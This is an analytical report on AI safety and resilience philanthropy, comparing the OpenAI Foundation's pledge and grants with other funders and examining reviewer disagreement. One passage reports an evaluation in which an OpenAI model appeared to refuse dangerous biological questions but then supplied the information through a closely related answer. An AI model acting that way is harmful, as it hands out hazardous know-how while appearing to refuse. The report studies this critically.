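The $25 billion covers both health and resilience, and the foundation doesn't seem to have said how it will divide the money. It could spend $24 billion on health and still meet the pledge. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the foundation hadn't said how quickly it would make the grants, and six months later the foundation's most precise timeline was still "in the years ahead".

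The foundation doesn't appear to have attached formal conditions to the pledge, but its ability to pay depends on OpenAI's value. The pledge equals about 18% of the equity the foundation held at the end of 2025, so OpenAI would have to lose more than four-fifths of its value before the foundation's shares could no longer cover the pledge.

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in four areas: life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programs. Only health and resilience count towards the $25 billion pledge. Even if those two areas received $1 billion every year, the pledge would take 25 years to pay. The news headline *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty 2026) blurred the division between areas by linking the entire $1 billion to jobs that AI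 may destroy.

### What it means by AI resilience

OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the resilience program. His *Resilience in the age of AI*, published around the start of June 2026, defines AI resilience as "the ecosystem approach required to mitigate the risks of AI". His main comparison is with electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing bodies and a national electrical code. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that the foundation now sees alignment as one part of the problem.

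This is much broader than societal resilience as one of the six categories of defensive work. Zaremba's four initial areas fall mostly under other categories:

| Area | What the foundation wants to support | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Bio-resilience | Keeping dangerous materials and expertise from attackers, early detection, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, medical countermeasures | Biological defence |
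| Cyber-resilience | Protecting important organisations that can't afford strong defences, and preparing for new threats from more advanced AI | Cyber defence |
| AI model safety | Independent evaluators, public infrastructure for checking models in use, alignment research | Alignment and oversight; securing and verifying AI systems |
| AI's impact on young people | Independent research on learning, development and human connection | Societal resilience, loosely |

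A large sum "for resilience" could therefore go to face masks or alignment research. Epistemic and coordination tools are not among the four areas.

Zaremba says he chose areas with large, near-term risks where the foundation could have an immediate effect. On cybersecurity, he also makes the familiar argument that big companies can pay for their own protection but many other important organisations cannot. He concedes that AI companies already spend heavily on model safety, but wants institutions outside them to work on it too.

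The list is still changing. Observer's account of the March plans mentions model safety, young people and biological threats, but not cybersecurity. Zaremba also describes the economic effects of AI as part of the resilience agenda, although the foundation runs a separate program for them. That program has a budget of $250 million, according to The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников и экономик*. Resilience funding looks far larger if the program is included.

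### The grants by date

In 2024, before the reorganisation, the nonprofit gave away about $7.6 million. Observer lists $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, evidently the AI Safety Fund, and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on aligning superhuman AI. At least a quarter of that small budget therefore went to AI safety. The announcements since then look quite different:

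| Date | Program | Recipients and purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Community | 208 US nonprofits, free to spend the money as they choose | $40.5 million |
| Spring 2026 | Community | Second group of nonprofits, many using AI for health | $9.5 million |
| April 2026 | Health | First life sciences grants, centred on Alzheimer's disease | $100 million |
| Around the end of May 2026 | Economic | Budget for work on jobs and the economy, no recipients named | $250 million |
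| Around the start of June 2026 | Resilience | Grants still being finalised, no recipients named | More than $130 million |
| August 2026, apparently | Resilience | SecureBio Detection, for faster detection of pathogens | $17.2 million |
| September 2026 | Health | Nonprofits and universities building public scientific datasets | More than $125 million |
| October 2026 | Community | 163 US nonprofits | $50 million |

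The foundation funded community groups first, then health, then resilience. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes the first two community rounds, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the third. The community grants had a head start because OpenAI had promised the initial $50 million in July 2025, before the foundation received its shares. The December grants were also quicker to design than grants for a new pathogen-detection system, because they were unrestricted and averaged about $195,000. They account for nearly all of the roughly $41 million that the tax filing shows for 2025.

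The health grants are easier to compare with resilience funding, because both count towards the $25 billion. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) justify the September grants by applying the public goods argument to scientific data. One recipient, OpenADMET, will produce open data and run competitions to test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs and distributes a drug.

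The public announcements cover only part of the money. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a brief Chinese news report from December 2026, says the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and paid out hundreds of millions. The awards in the table since the start of April total about $300 million, so roughly $700 million in approved grants either has no publicly named recipient or appears in announcements that the search missed. It is also unclear how much of the money already paid went to each program.

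OpenAI, the company, also makes grants that are easy to mistake for the foundation's. It gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to* describes another grant, to the Nuclear Threat Initiative for sharing warnings of biological threats. In August 2026 the company chose 14 projects on economic opportunity and resilience from more than 400 proposals. The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) reports that the projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models.

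The company's largest commitment is $1 billion for cyberdefence, announced in September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), the company offers AI tools, training and technical help to organisations that run essential services, starting in the United States. The amount equals the minimum the foundation planned to invest across all its programs in a year. But part of the commitment is access to OpenAI's own products, which may also win the company customers, so it isn't comparable to $1 billion in grants.

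### What SecureBio will do with $17.2 million

SecureBio Detection looks for unknown pathogens, including engineered ones, in wastewater and nasal swabs, using the method that the Launch Sequence proposed for a federal system. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* says the grant should make a usable result available three days after a sample is taken, instead of 14. If infections doubled every four days, an alarm 11 days earlier would come when about a seventh as many people had been infected.

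Most of the gain in speed will come from better transport, automated laboratory work and faster data processing rather than new science. SecureBio also plans to raise its output to 80 billion pairs of genetic reads a week, add three cities to its nasal swab program, and pay outside experts to look for ways an attacker could evade the system. Its laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because of the cost of supplies, a problem that a year's funding can fix.

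SecureBio says protecting a whole country would take much more money than this grant provides. It hopes to show other funders that fast detection works and what a full system would cost. The Launch Sequence proposal asked for up to $100 million a year, nearly six times this grant. The foundation's first visible choice in resilience was follow-on funding for SecureBio's detection work, which Coefficient Giving had already supported.

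### Why 0.07% says little about priorities

The SecureBio grant is 0.07% of the $25 billion pledge, or 0.14% of the amount for resilience if the foundation intended half the pledge for that purpose. Zaremba said $130 million in grants were being finalised. If that figure includes SecureBio, the grants would total about 0.5% of the whole pledge.

These percentages are low mainly because the pledge is so large and the program is new. Spending $12.5 billion on resilience evenly over ten years would take $1.25 billion a year, more than the minimum the foundation set for all four programs in its first year. The foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* describes the resilience team as small, with many workstreams. Large grants also take time to investigate. SecureBio's discussions with Yo Shavit, who later moved from OpenAI to the foundation, began in May 2025, about 15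 months before the grant became public.

As with Coefficient's grants, some recipients may delay or avoid announcing their awards. If health researchers announce theirs sooner, a count of named grants will understate resilience's share.

Comparing resilience with health is more informative than looking at its share of the pledge, because the same foundation was starting both programs at about the same time. Health has at least $225 million in announced grants, 13 times the one named resilience grant. If the $130 million is included, health leads by less than two to one. Health also had an advantage in Jacob Trefethen, who came from Coefficient Giving with grantmaking experience. Its lead could reflect the foundation's preference, or the foundation could have found good health projects sooner. A resilience program that still had few grants after several years of full staffing would be much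 stronger evidence of low priority.

### Whether it will fund what OpenAI might dislike

Taylor presented the foundation's stake as an advantage, because the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the foundation can give away. That stake also gives the foundation a reason to avoid some grants. If a new law cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation's equity would lose $1.4 billion, based on its value at the end of 2025. A foundation that followed its financial interest would prefer defences such as patching software and detecting outbreaks, which let OpenAI keep releasing more capable models. It would be less keen to fund a campaign for strict licensing or an investigation of OpenAI's safety record.

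Taylor also chairs both organisations, and their boards are almost identical. In its 2024 tax return, OpenAI counted eight of the nonprofit's nine voting board members as independent, but that test mainly concerns pay and business dealings, so someone can pass it while also overseeing the company. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, this governance structure is what has most alarmed nonprofit leaders and watchdogs. More than 60 organisations have joined Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that wants the charity's assets to serve the public.

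The SecureBio grant neither confirms nor refutes the critics' suspicion. It fits the suspicion because pathogen detection places no limits on AI companies. But detection would also help if OpenAI's own safeguards failed, and funders and authors outside OpenAI had already chosen the same approach on its merits.

This grant has safeguards because another part of SecureBio tests OpenAI's models for biological risks. The foundation's money may pay only for detection, and the grant doesn't restrict what anyone at SecureBio may research, publish or say. The AI team has its own leaders and budget. In April 2026, while the foundation was still considering the grant, that team published a critical assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It found that on several benchmarks the model appeared to refuse dangerous questions, then supplied the information through a closely related answer. The assessment is good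 evidence that the pending grant didn't stop the team from criticizing OpenAI, though a gradual drift towards kinder assessments would be harder to spot. OpenAI also paid for the assessment, which is a closer financial tie than the grant.

These safeguards protect recipients' freedom after selection, but they don't stop the foundation from passing over applicants whose work would hurt OpenAI. SecureBio's grant grew out of private conversations rather than an open call, and the foundation doesn't seem to have published conflict-of-interest rules for selecting resilience grants. It has addressed a narrower concern in its community program, which it calls "product-agnostic" because recipients may use any company's AI tools or none.

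Grants for model safety will be a better test. Zaremba wants to fund independent institutions that evaluate models, and a well-funded evaluator could publish findings that delay an OpenAI release. But his plans for the four areas don't include slowing AI development, and no recipient of a model safety grant from the new program is publicly known yet.

Even well-chosen grants could reduce the pressure on OpenAI. Developers might relax their safeguards if they expected others to catch an outbreak early. That effect is probably small, since earlier detection won't prevent an attack and companies would still face legal liability and damage to their reputations. A greater risk is that OpenAI will cite the foundation's grants when critics or regulators ask it to do something more expensive.

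Because the foundation controls OpenAI, it could also order the company to delay a model or strengthen its safeguards, which no other funder in these cases could do. Such a decision would not appear in a list of grants.

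## The programs compared, and why their orderings differ

The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, more than 16,000 times the maximum that the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) could have spent on its fellows' stipends. Because pledged money has not necessarily been paid, the table below separates money promised, awarded and paid. It converts pounds at $1.34, the rate OpenAI used for its gift to the Alignment Project. A blank cell means the figure is unknown.

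| Program | Promised | Awarded | Paid | Awards | Average award | Success rate | Leading category | AI as | Continued? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Sequence, 2025 | $1 billion NSF program | | | 1 known recipient | | No applications | Science funding, outside the six | Both | New call, one plan published |
| AI Cyber Challenge | $30.9m | $30.3m | $30.3m | 17 prizes | $1.7m | 17% | Cyber defence | Tool | Ended as planned |
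| Systemic AI Safety Grants | $11.4m | Up to $5.4m | | 20 | Up to $0.27m | Up to 6.7% | Societal resilience | Object | |
| Challenge Fund | $6.7m | | | | | | | Object | |
| Alignment Project | $36.2m | Up to $36.2m | | 60 | Up to $0.6m | Up to 7.5% | Alignment | Object | No second round in 2026 |
| FLF fellowship | | $0.75–1.5m | $0.75–1.5m | About 30 | $25,000–50,000 | | Epistemic and coordination tools | Tool | Competition, no second cohort |
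| Coefficient Giving, earlier call | | $15.7m | | 23 | $0.68m | | Alignment | Object | Some recipients funded again |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 call | $40m | | | | | | Alignment | Object | Closed, may reopen |
| Coefficient Giving, all published AI safety grants of 2025 | | About $400m | | 226 | $1.8m | | | | Yes |
| AI Safety Fund, second round | $10m for the whole fund | Over $5m | | 11 | Over $0.45m | Up to 11% | Securing and verifying AI | Object | Two earlier recipients funded again |
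| OpenAI Foundation, resilience | $25 billion, shared with health | $17.2m | | 1 named | $17.2m | No open call | Biological defence | Tool | Too early |

The 17% for the AI Cyber Challenge is the share of the 42 teams that became finalists, which was seven. The challenge's average counts each prize separately, although some teams won several, and excludes the small integration payments. The 226 grants include some from Coefficient's 2025 call, so those two rows overlap.

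### Three rankings of the six categories

Ranking the categories requires assigning each award to one of them. The count below covers the programs' own calls and prizes, the grants to The Great Refactor's author, and the OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio. It assumes that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paid the maximum for each Systemic Safety grant and awarded all £27 million of the Alignment Project. It leaves out the Challenge Fund and most of Coefficient's grants because outsiders can't sort them into categories.

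Awards for testing what an AI model could help an attacker do are the hardest to classify. They count here as securing and verifying AI systems, because outsiders use the tests to check a developer's product. That puts six of the AI Safety Fund's 11 awards in this category.

| Category | Money (rank) | Awards (rank) | Known continuation (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and oversight research | $54.3m (1) | 90 (1) | $160m for Resolution (1) |
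| Cyber defence | $30.8m (2) | 19 (3) | $0.8m in integration prizes (3=) |
| Biological defence | $17.7m (3) | 2 (6) | $17.2m for SecureBio, which Coefficient had already supported (2) |
| Societal resilience | $3.5m (4) | 13 (4) | None known (6) |
| Securing and verifying AI systems | $3.3m (5) | 8 (5) | Two repeat grants, about $0.9m (3=) |
| Epistemic and coordination tools | $1.2–2.0m (6) | 31, plus the competition's prizes (2) | $0.2m competition (5) |

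Alignment comes first in all three columns. The other categories rank differently by money than by number of awards. The rank correlation between the two orders (1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other) is 0.26 for all six categories and −0.30 without alignment. Epistemic tools received many tiny awards, while biological defence received two, one of them very large.

The rankings by money and by continuation agree more closely, with a correlation of 0.70, but partly because SecureBio's grant counts in both. Counting Resolution as a continuation is also debatable, because it is a new organisation, although some of its founders came from Timaeus, which Coefficient had funded before. Excluding Resolution would put biological defence first on continuation.

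Alignment would have $22.5 million and lose first place in money to cyber defence if AISI had only its original £15 million and Coefficient's earlier call were excluded because it dates from 2021. A single award could change the positions of resilience and of securing AI systems. Cyber defence ranks third by number of awards if prizes are counted. Counting teams instead gives it between 9 and 15 awards, which might put it below resilience.

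### How much depends on the largest sums

Newspapers rarely report awards sorted this carefully. They report the largest number a funder announces, and a ranking built from those numbers depends almost entirely on which of them it includes:

| What the total includes | Total | Largest item | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest sum announced for each program | $26.5 billion | OpenAI Foundation, health and resilience | 94% |
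| Without the $25 billion pledge | $1.5 billion | NSF program, science funding | 67% |
| Without the NSF program either | $0.5 billion | Coefficient Giving, AI safety | 80% |
| Without Coefficient either | $97 million | Alignment Project | 37% |

The highest priority is resilience (or health) in the first row, faster science in the second and AI safety in the third. The largest item makes up at least half of the total in every row except the last, where the AI Cyber Challenge is close behind with 32%. The sums also cover different periods. Coefficient spent its $400 million in one year, while the OpenAI Foundation has set no deadline for its pledge. Adding OpenAI's $1 billion for cyber defence, which comes from the company and not the foundation, would put cyber defence level with science in the second row.

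The list of awards is a better basis for a ranking because it includes no money that has only been promised. The awards total $111 million, less than half a percent of the headline total.

### The awards and Forethought's priorities

Six of the nine applications on Forethought's list fall under epistemic and coordination tools, the category that received the least money, at most 2% of the money counted. SecureBio's detection system and the AI Safety Fund's award to the Caltech team for detecting protein-based threats also fit the list, under pandemic monitoring. In total, awards that match Forethought's applications come to about $19 million, or 17% of the money counted. Without the SecureBio grant, the share would be about 2%.

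The comparison isn't exact, because Forethought's recommendation was for a share of people, not money. It said that about 30% of those working on existential risk should already be focusing on AI applications, and that this share might eventually rise to more than half. Thirty fellows make up a larger share of the people in that small field than their stipends do of its funding.

Funders are closer to Forethought in supporting work that uses AI as a tool, which receives about 45% of the money and 31% of the awards. But nearly all of that money is in the SecureBio grant and the AI Cyber Challenge, and the subject of the Challenge is marginal to Forethought's list.

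FLF's fellowship matches the list best, but it isn't independent support for the list, because Forethought discloses that FLF supported the work of one of the essay's co-authors. FLF may have been persuaded by the argument, or it may have chosen to support someone who already held the same view.

A funder who agreed with Forethought might still spend little now, because AI will soon make some work much cheaper and Forethought suggests waiting where that is realistic. Such a funder could rank fact-checking tools highly and plan to pay for them in 2028. But Forethought also wanted people to move into the area now, so waiting can't account for much of the gap.

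### Some work costs more

SecureBio received at least 11 times as much as all of FLF's fellows together, partly because sequencing costs more than the laptop and model credits a fellow needs to build a fact-checking tool. SecureBio plans to produce 80 billion pairs of genetic reads a week. At $1,000 per billion pairs, slightly above the price its sister project reported, that costs $80,000 a week, or $4.2 million a year, excluding sample collection.

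Much of this difference disappears when funding is compared per person per year. The ELLIS Institute's grant from the Alignment Project is at most $134,000 per researcher per year, if it is within the usual maximum, and FLF's stipends were equivalent to $108,000–217,000 a year. So the two programs paid about the same per person, even though the average Alignment Project award was at least ten times as large as a fellow's stipend.

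If the ELLIS grant is typical, the Alignment Project's £27 million pays for about 270 years of research. FLF's 30 fellows worked for 12 weeks each, or about seven years in total. Cost explains why each fellow received so little, but not why the Alignment Project bought nearly 40 times as much work. Some of its money will have gone on computing, but even if half did, the ratio would be about 20.

The difference in total labour could reflect priorities, or just that AISI's coalition had more to spend than FLF. Telling these apart would require a single funder choosing between areas at similar prices. AISI's Challenge Fund did that for alignment and societal resilience, but there is no public list of winners.

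### Some fields have more people who can apply

The Alignment Project drew over 800 applicants. Coefficient, by contrast, started designing organisations itself, partly because it had received no good applications to fill many important gaps. A funder in that position could try offering more money, and Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, has estimated how much more it would take.

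Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied targeted calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which typically set aside $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. He compared the text of each call with the earlier publications of scientists who might apply, using an algorithm that scores two documents as similar if both often mention the same rare topics. He then looked at which competitions the scientists entered. If they enter a competition far from their earlier work only when it offers a lot of money, their choices reveal how much money makes up for a given change of subject.

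Getting scientists to change topic takes a lot of money. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary of the research, Myers (2019) estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change topic by 30%, a common size of change in his data. None of the NIH's usual grants is that large. By the equivalent estimate in the appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, a typical scientist would need four times the expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their earlier work. Most outsiders would hardly notice a change of field that small. For a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing one for the monkey equivalent of HIV.

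A scientist's closeness to a call affects the chance of applying mainly at the very top of the scale. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the closest 1% of scientists had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

These estimates make the Alignment Project's range of applicants surprising. With an average award of £450,000 and a 7.5% chance of winning, an application was worth about £34,000 in expectation, far too little to get a scientist to change research direction even slightly. AISI seems to have got round this by reducing how much applicants had to change. It sorted its questions by discipline, so the economists Bergemann and Morris could apply the mechanism design they already knew to a new problem.

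An award list in a young field therefore mostly shows who was already working on related topics. If a call names six areas and the awards fall into two, the other four may have had nobody whose work was close enough to make applying worthwhile. The list is also weak evidence of how long the new work will last. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more, and closer to the call's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. Counting a field's researchers from its awards would therefore include many who were about to leave.

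Biomedical scientists may be unusually hard to draw into a new subject, since a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs over $100,000. Programmers can change subject more cheaply. About 40 people came to the 2025 hackathon on AI for epistemics to build prototypes for a share of $10,000. So a shortage of applicants doesn't explain the small number of prototypes well, though people who can run a proper trial of one may be much scarcer. Myers finds that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the calls' extra cost.

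A funder could show whether its grants reflect its preferences or a shortage of good applicants by publishing how many good proposals it received and rejected in each area. If it funded every good proposal and had money left, good applicants were scarce. If it rejected good work in one area to fund weaker work in another, it preferred the second area. FLF's competition comes closest to providing this record, because FLF offered to enlarge the prize pool for strong entries but barely did so.

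### Some funders look for what others neglect

AISI chose areas for the Alignment Project that it thought the AI safety community underrated. The NIH does something similar with its targeted calls. Its staff repeatedly told Myers that they write them to fill "portfolio gaps", meaning areas of science where the agency has no active grants. The calls are therefore closer to a list of subjects the NIH has neglected than a list of its favourites. Thomas Insel, when he directed the National Institute of Mental Health, said that such calls also helped risky work that might do badly in ordinary review.

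AISI, Coefficient and the AI Safety Fund all paid mostly for research on AI systems, and left epistemic tools to FLF. If the funders in these six cases had mainly looked for neglected work, and roughly agreed on what was important, they would have spread out across different areas. A funder could still think that alignment is neglected because it needs billions, but that judgment depends mostly on how important the funder thinks alignment is, which makes it a priority in the ordinary sense.

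Neglect is a better explanation for differences within alignment. Four of the eight areas Coefficient marked as favourites were in adversarial machine learning, where its evaluators had experience. AISI invited economists, statisticians and learning theorists. The two funders may have had much the same view of the field's needs, with AISI choosing areas it thought others would neglect.

A funder that chose an area because it was neglected should move away once someone else's money arrives, while one that simply prefers the area will stay. Resolution's $160 million makes it possible to test which kind of funder AISI is, by seeing whether its next academic scheme covers alignment again. A change of subject could also be due to the departure of AISI's alignment researchers.

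### Contests favour problems with a checkable answer

The AI Cyber Challenge accounts for 98% of the money for cyber defence, so the category's second place depends on DARPA's decision to hold a contest. DARPA could judge seven systems around the clock because it knew where it had planted the flaws. It could score a proof of a flaw by whether the proof made the software fail, but nobody could score a proposal for averting a war between two countries that way.

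The organisers had no answer key for the real flaws, and the count rose from 18 to 27 as engineers kept checking. CyberScoop reported on the day of the results that the systems had patched 11 of the real flaws in Java programs and none of those in C, the language of much critical software.

But DARPA also gave up some ease of scoring for a more useful problem. It moved from what *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's description of its system, calls "a contrived computer architecture" to real open-source software, which was harder to set up and judge. DARPA's later program, AI Forge, also covers subjects with no simple test of success, and pays for them through research proposals instead of prizes. So how easily work can be checked seems to affect how DARPA pays for it more than whether DARPA pays for it. If DARPA publishes AI Forge's budget, it would show whether work that is harder to check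 gets as much money.

Funders can also run a contest without an answer key. FLF held one on the origin of COVID-19 and the healthiness of eggs, and judges compared the entries by hand. Its top prize was $50,000, compared with DARPA's $4 million. FLF has much less money than DARPA, so the gap doesn't show how much harder the questions were to judge. Still, few funders would want to award $4 million based on a judgement that half the field might dispute.

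Funders can also pay to make a field's results easier to check. Forethought argues that a good measure of performance speeds up a technology because developers can train systems on it and compete to score well on it. It suggests benchmarks for negotiation tools, for example, and thinks a prize for better benchmarks could sometimes do more than paying for data directly. If a funder wants a field to grow and the obstacle is judging results, it would probably fund such measures. A funder that neither funds them nor makes ordinary grants in the field probably has another reason for staying out.

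### A mandate limits what a funder may pay for

Public bodies can fund only work that fits their remit, which may not be the work they think matters most. AISI works on advanced AI, so its lack of grants for pathogen detection doesn't show that it considers pandemics unimportant. ARPA-H, a health agency, could justify helping to fund the AI Cyber Challenge because hospitals depend on vulnerable software.

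Staff also have some freedom within a mandate. Members of Congress regularly ask the NIH for research on particular diseases, and those diseases often appear in its targeted calls. During the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for work on the virus. The NIH responded, as Myers describes, with a call for countermeasures against a range of pathogens, including bacteria that resist antibiotics. That call reflected both Congress's concern and the staff's, but a reader who saw only the awards for Zika or only those for bacteria would credit just one of them. AISI funded a philosophical project on hard choices through a scheme about the spread of AI in society, which suggests similar freedom.

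Adding up spending across all of one government's bodies would remove much of this effect. If British spending on AI for public health were small across every department, that would be much better evidence of low priority than AISI's record, but no total across departments seems to exist.

Private funders' choices show their priorities more clearly, because charity law lets them support any of the six categories. Coefficient and FLF were both worried about extreme risks from AI, and both could have funded either alignment research or tools for human reasoning. Coefficient's technical call covered only the safety of AI systems, while FLF paid people to build reasoning tools. Neither cost nor mandate explains this difference, so it is the best evidence in these cases that two funders disagree about what matters, although Coefficient may support reasoning tools through another team.

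### How much of an award list is chance

A funder with fixed priorities and a steady supply of applicants would still produce a different list if different people reviewed the proposals. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) asked 43 reviewers to rate applications from the same set of 25, following the NIH's procedure. They found no agreement among the reviewers about quality, and the result of a review seemed to depend more on who read the application than on what was in it.

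Panel discussion brings reviewers on the same panel closer together, but it doesn't make different panels agree. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them.

The NIH experiment was a hard test of reviewer agreement because it used only applications that the agency had eventually funded, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains. Reviewers would probably agree more if some of the proposals were terrible. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024), 605 experienced reviewers scored summaries of invented proposals. Agreement was 0.61 for a proposal with no weaknesses and about 0.27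 for those with a risky method, a less convincing investigator or both. Some reviewers scored the same summaries again two weeks later, and the 26 who rescored the proposal with only a risky method gave overall scores unrelated to their earlier ones. If other reviewers behave like this, luck matters most for the ambitious projects that funders of AI safety often ask for.

A much larger study covers 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the applications themselves. For a single reviewer, the share, known as reliability, was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviewers helps, according to a standard formula in which *n* is the number of reviewers and *r* the reliability of one:

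reliability of the average = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If one reviewer's score has a reliability (*r*) of 0.25, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.5, and the average of nine has 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. To reach that threshold, the four funders would have needed 8–14 reviewers per application, but they typically used three to five. Choosing better reviewers might not help much, because specialists disagreed roughly 15% more than ordinary panel members, and consistently harsh or generous reviewers accounted for little of the disagreement.

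Reviewers agree more in some schemes. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among the experts who assess research fellowships and training schemes for the European Union. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason, which would fit Schmaling and Gallo's result for the proposal without weaknesses.

Final decisions matter more than scores for interpreting an award list. The NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for machine learning research, sent a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, analysed the 882 of these papers that remained under review. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions. Most papers were rejected by both committees, but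 of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half.

The committees agreed less when the standard was stricter. One marked 29 papers as good enough for a talk or other special mention and the other marked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Allowing for borderline papers that could reasonably have gone either way lowers the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. The Alignment Project accepted 7.5% of applicants, while the acceptance rate for papers in this experiment was about 23%. If the project's reviewers were no more consistent than these committees, a second set of reviewers would have replaced more than half of the 60 winners.

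The choice of reviewers could change which subject ranks first within a call. The AI Safety Fund made 11 awards, including four for AI agents and three each for biosecurity and cybersecurity. If new reviewers replaced half of the 11 with awards from the same mix of subjects, a subject with three awards would typically gain or lose one, enough to erase the lead of AI agents.

Disagreement between reviewers matters much less for comparisons between programs. AISI's reviewers could have picked 60 other projects for the Alignment Project, but all 60 would still have been about alignment, because AISI had chosen the subject before anyone applied. Most of the 90 alignment awards in the count come from calls like this, so reviewer disagreement can't explain why alignment has so many more awards than biological defence, which has two.
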